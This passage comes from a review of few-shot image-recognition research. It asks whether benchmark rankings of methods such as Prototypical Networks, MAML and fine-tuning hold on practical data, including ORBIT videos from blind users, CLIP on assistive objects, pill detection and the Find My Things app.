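Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues tested four methods with a ResNet-18 backbone pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on videos from the 44 training users. They also trained the same methods on Meta-Dataset, the mixture of ten standard image collections, and tested them on the same 17 people. The table gives frame accuracy in per cent. Fine-tuning here means training a new classifier on a frozen backbone.

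| Method | Trained on ORBIT, clean test | Trained on ORBIT, cluttered test | Trained on Meta-Dataset, clean test | Trained on Meta-Dataset, cluttered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 69.5 | 53.7 | 61.0 | 48.5 |
| MAML | 70.6 | 51.7 | 42.6 | 24.4 |
| CNAPs | 66.2 | 51.5 | 51.9 | 41.6 |
| Prototypical Networks | 65.2 | 50.3 | 59.0 | 47.0 |

On cluttered videos, even methods trained on this kind of video labelled only about half the frames correctly. On average, the first correct label came 14% to 21% of the way through the video, or two to three seconds into a typical clip.

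Clutter in the test lowered scores more than training on a different dataset did. Prototypical Networks scored 15 points lower on the cluttered test than on the clean one, while training them on Meta-Dataset instead of the ORBIT videos lowered their cluttered score by only 3 points. For fine-tuning, the losses were 16 and 5 points. Standard benchmarks hardly test for a shift from clean to cluttered pictures, because they draw the support and query pictures of a class from the same pool.

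Accuracy also varied widely between people. For some test users, the frame accuracy of Prototypical Networks was as low as 25%. Accuracy was higher with fewer objects. Prototypical Networks scored 78% when the team limited everyone to two objects in both training and testing, and 48% when the limit was eight.

### Whether the benchmark order held

Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues did not train any models on miniImageNet, so the nearest comparison is with the 5-shot miniImageNet results of Chen and colleagues, who also used a ResNet-18. Plain fine-tuning scored highest there, with Prototypical Networks just behind and MAML another 8 points lower.

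The three methods kept that order on ORBIT after training on Meta-Dataset, with MAML 23 points behind Prototypical Networks on cluttered videos. Part of that gap may come from a badly chosen step size, as in the original Meta-Dataset results. After training on ORBIT's own videos, MAML was slightly ahead of Prototypical Networks on cluttered videos and 5 points ahead on clean ones. As in the bird experiments, the order depended on the training data.

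The small gaps between methods on cluttered videos are less certain than the published margins of error suggest. Those margins are under 2 points, but they appear to be calculated as if five runs on the same videos were independent evidence. The margin for video accuracy implies about 1,500 results, which is five runs on roughly 300 videos. If the runs mostly agree with each other, the true margins are about twice as wide, and fine-tuning's 3.4-point lead over Prototypical Networks could be due to chance. One test user also supplied about ten times as many cluttered videos per object as the average, and the score weights every video equally.

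Later work reversed the order. *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* introduced a way to train meta-learning methods on larger images without running out of memory, and tested it on ORBIT. The original experiments had shrunk every frame to 84 by 84 pixels, the size of a miniImageNet image. The table gives frame accuracy on cluttered videos, in per cent. Simple CNAPs is a variant of CNAPs that compares each query with class averages.

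| Method | 84 pixels, ResNet-18 | 224 pixels, ResNet-18 | 224 pixels, EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 53.7 | 56.7 | 63.1 |
| Simple CNAPs | 53.9 | 57.5 | 65.6 |
| MAML | 51.7 | 59.3 | 64.6 |
| CNAPs | 51.5 | 58.2 | 63.3 |
| Prototypical Networks | 50.3 | 61.4 | 66.3 |

Prototypical Networks went from last to first, and fine-tuning fell to last. Larger images and a newer backbone together added 9 to 16 points to every method's score, while the best and worst methods in any one column differed by at most 5 points. Someone building such a system in 2021 would have gained more from changing the image size and backbone than from using the ranking to choose a method.

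A method's advantage can also shrink when the videos are cluttered. *Contextual Squeeze-and-Excitation for Efficient Few-Shot Image Classification* (2022) introduces a method that, after training on Meta-Dataset, was 2 points more accurate than fine-tuning on ORBIT's clean videos but only marginally more accurate on the cluttered ones. *Improving ProtoNet for Few-Shot Video Object Recognition* (2022) reports that a modified version of an older method, Prototypical Networks, won the first ORBIT competition against 11 other entries with a gain of 8% over the baseline.

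### CLIP on the same objects

Large pretrained models also do worse on these videos than on web pictures. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP on pictures from blind and low-vision users and on two collections from the web. Every task had the same number of classes, and CLIP received only the class names. Its accuracy averaged 15 percentage points lower on the users' pictures. The gap was 6.7 points for the best version and 22.8 for the worst.

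They then gave CLIP five example frames of each object and classified new frames by the nearest class average. Each task had 20 objects. They scored objects that mainly help blind people, such as guide canes and Braille displays, separately from ordinary belongings. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 25 versions.

| Objects | Clean, names only | Clean, five examples | Cluttered, names only | Cluttered, five examples |
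|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive objects | 41.8 | 86.2 | 25.8 | 54.5 |
| Ordinary objects | 58.9 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 69.1 |

Five examples almost closed the gap between the two kinds of object on clean videos, but left a gap of nearly 15 points on cluttered ones, where using 40 examples didn't help. A developer who tested only on clean videos would therefore wrongly conclude that a few examples make up for what CLIP didn't learn about guide canes.

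Much of that knowledge is probably missing because assistive objects are rare in the training data. They appeared 16 to 17 times less often than ordinary objects in the captions of three web collections used to train models like CLIP. When CLIP was given only the objects' names, more pretraining data raised its accuracy on both kinds, but the difference in accuracy stayed about the same.

With other factors held constant, poor lighting lowered CLIP's names-only accuracy on ORBIT's clean videos by 23 points, and blur lowered it by 11.

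### Pills in a box

Patients who take several medicines often keep their pills together in a divided box, where the pills overlap and the plastic reflects light. *Evaluating Few-Shot Pill Recognition Under Visual Domain Shift* (Chu, Tarroni and Li, 2026) tests whether an object detector can learn to recognize new pills under those conditions.

They first trained the detector on one of two collections. CURE has 8,973 pictures of 196 kinds of pill, with one pill per picture, taken under controlled conditions. MEDISEG has 8,262 pictures of only 32 kinds, but they often show several pills together, sometimes in pill boxes. The detector then learned five new kinds of pill from one, five or ten labelled examples of each, taken from a third collection that resembles real use.

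With one example, the detector reached an accuracy of 98.9% after training on CURE and 99.4% after training on MEDISEG. These figures are averages over the last 500 of 2,000 training steps, so they probably measure accuracy on the examples the detector was learning from. Accuracy also fell slightly as the number of examples rose, which would be odd for new pictures but makes sense if the detector had more pictures to fit.

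The harder test, which used 133 separate pictures in which pills overlap heavily, is more informative. The table shows the percentage of pills that the detector named correctly and the percentage it missed. Both appear to be shares of the same total, and if so, the remainder is the percentage it named wrongly.

| First training | Examples per pill | Named correctly | Missed | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
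| CURE | 1 | 13.1 | 81.6 | 5.3 |
| CURE | 5 | 37.2 | 46.5 | 16.3 |
| CURE | 10 | 55.8 | 34.2 | 10.0 |
| MEDISEG | 1 | 40.6 | 51.3 | 8.1 |
| MEDISEG | 5 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 12.9 |
| MEDISEG | 10 | 74.0 | 21.0 | 5.0 |

Most errors were missed pills, which a benchmark of images already cropped to a single object can't measure. Even the best version missed a fifth of the pills, far too many for a system meant to catch medication errors.

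Chu and colleagues conclude that realistic training pictures matter more than dataset size or the number of examples. MEDISEG's advantage over CURE was large, at 18 to 27 points, even though MEDISEG has far fewer kinds of pill. But the datasets' labels also differ. In CURE, the box that marks the pill covers the whole picture, so a detector trained on it isn't trained to locate a pill within a scene. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better boxes rather than more realistic pictures.

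The number of examples also mattered a great deal on overlapping pills. The detector scored 55.8% with ten examples after CURE training, compared with 40.6% with one example after MEDISEG training. The study tested only one detector and didn't compare it with a simpler method, so it can't show whether a benchmark ranking would hold for pills.

### Do better ImageNet models help on practical datasets?

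The largest test of whether improvements carry over to practical data used full-size training sets, not few-shot ones. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) fine-tuned 19 networks, whose accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 57% to 83%, on each of six datasets. Experts had collected these pictures to solve particular problems, such as screening for eye disease in rural areas. The smallest training set had 2,930 pictures in five classes, an average of nearly 600 per class, while the few-shot tests above rarely use more than 50 per class.

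For each dataset, they fitted a straight line,

score on the dataset ≈ a + b × (accuracy on ImageNet)

The slope b is the number of points a network gains on the dataset for each extra point on ImageNet. The table gives the slopes for networks above 70% on ImageNet. Each dataset has its own metric, rescaled from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Classes | Training pictures | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 28 | 22,582 | 0.29 |
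| Animals in camera traps | 15 | 14,071 | 0.11 |
| Melanoma in skin images | 2 | 46,372 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 5 | 17,118 | 0.02 |
| Eye damage from diabetes | 5 | 2,930 | 0.01 |
| Land use in satellite images | 10 | 21,600 | 0.00 |

A network that is 10 points better on ImageNet would score about 3 points higher on the protein images, 1 point higher on the camera traps and half a point higher or less on the other four datasets. Across all 19 networks, the trends were clearly upward. So the early, large improvements on ImageNet helped with practical problems, but the later ones mostly didn't.

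A flat line can also mean that a dataset has no room for improvement. The satellite images have almost none, since every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5% on them. The eye images do have room, since varying the colours and shapes of the training pictures more strongly raised the score by about 3 points, more than a newer network did. On cassava leaves, the winner of a public competition got 89.5%, 89.4% and 88.8% from three very different networks, but 91.3% from combining models.

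A dataset's visual similarity to ImageNet was a poor predictor of whether it would benefit. Cassava photographs look much more like ImageNet pictures than images of stained proteins do, but only the protein dataset had a steep slope.

### Why an earlier study found steadier transfer

Kornblith and colleagues had found the opposite in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2019). Across 12 datasets, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy consistently did better after transfer. Simon Kornblith co-wrote both studies, so the conflicting results don't come from rival research groups.

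Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to the datasets. The 12 in the earlier study covered subjects from food to aircraft, but all came from the web, often through keyword searches on sites such as Flickr. The six practical datasets are further from ImageNet than those 12, by a standard measure of distance between image features.

They also checked other explanations for the flat lines. The two studies used training sets of similar size. The practical datasets mostly have fewer classes, but so does CIFAR-10, one of the 12 web datasets. When they ran CIFAR-10 through their own procedure, they again found a strong link with ImageNet accuracy. A difference in training methods is therefore unlikely to explain the flat lines, although they tested this on only one dataset.

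Benchmark results may also carry over more reliably when networks are pretrained. Fang and colleagues describe a study by Tuggener and colleagues (2021) that tested 500 network designs on another set of datasets, several of which didn't come from the web. ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of performance on these datasets when the networks were trained from scratch on each one, and a better predictor when they started from ImageNet training.

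For four of the six practical datasets, a network's average score on the other five predicted its ranking on the remaining one better than its ImageNet accuracy did. A developer working with an unusual kind of image may therefore learn more from results on a few practical datasets than from small differences in ImageNet accuracy.

It is unclear how far this applies with only a few examples. With thousands of labelled pictures, a network can learn much of what it needs from them, so the quality of its starting features may matter less. With five pictures per class, the network depends heavily on those features, so a better backbone could help more, as it did on ORBIT. But DINOv2 and CLIP did not improve results on the few-shot satellite tasks in FEWTRANS.

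### From a benchmark to an app

In *Understanding Personalized Accessibility through Teachable AI*, Morrison, Grayson and colleagues (2023) used ORBIT to build a working product, Find My Things. The app learns an object from four short videos and then guides the user to it with sounds and vibration.

The team began with about 790 experiments on ORBIT and kept ten candidate models that were both highly accurate and fast. They compared these on new recordings made with the app, and also measured how often each model reported an object that wasn't there. They then put five of the models on phones, and team members held two phones side by side and searched for the same object with each. The team chose the winner by how well the app worked in use, because they judged that the remaining numerical differences didn't meaningfully affect the experience.

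They chose a Prototypical Network with a small EfficientNet-B0 backbone, which reached a frame accuracy of 69.8% on ORBIT. A CLIP backbone reached 74.8% but was much slower on a phone. With each of the three backbones tested, Prototypical Networks were 1 to 2 points more accurate than fine-tuning and adapted in 2 or 3 seconds on a powerful graphics card, while fine-tuning took 36 to 62. Speed mattered because it let users try an object straight away and teach it again if the model didn't recognize it.

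The team also found that accuracy was higher when the example frames were flawed. On ORBIT's test objects, accuracy was 90.5% when none of the example frames had both blur and poor framing, and 97.0% when 80% of them did. The frames the app has to recognise have the same faults, so flawed examples match them better.

In a trial, 15 blind or low-vision people used the app in their own surroundings. They made 116 searches, of which 86 ran without a technical fault. In 71 of those 86, or 83%, they found the object and reported that the app had helped at least somewhat. If the faulty searches count as failures, the success rate is 61%. The trial did not compare these searches with unaided ones, so users might have found some of the objects without the app.

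Recordings of the searches showed that the app located the object correctly 72.4% of the time when the object was in view and within four metres. This figure is not directly comparable with the 69.8% on ORBIT, which measures choosing among a person's objects rather than finding a known object in a scene. Users could succeed more often than either figure suggests because a search gives the app many frames in which to locate the object. According to Microsoft's *Find My Things*, the app has since been released as a feature of Seeing AI, the company's phone app for blind and low-vision people.

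Even this project doesn't show whether a benchmark ranking holds in real use. Morrison and colleagues gave the trial's users only one model and report no scores for the five finalists in the live comparison. Bennequin and colleagues had access to real industrial tasks but ran their published tests on public images. The few-shot comparisons on skin lesions, X-rays and fungi also used stored collections and randomly drawn tasks.

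None of these studies tests several methods with known miniImageNet scores in daily use. That would require running at least two of them in the same app, assigning users to them at random, and recording how often each fails.
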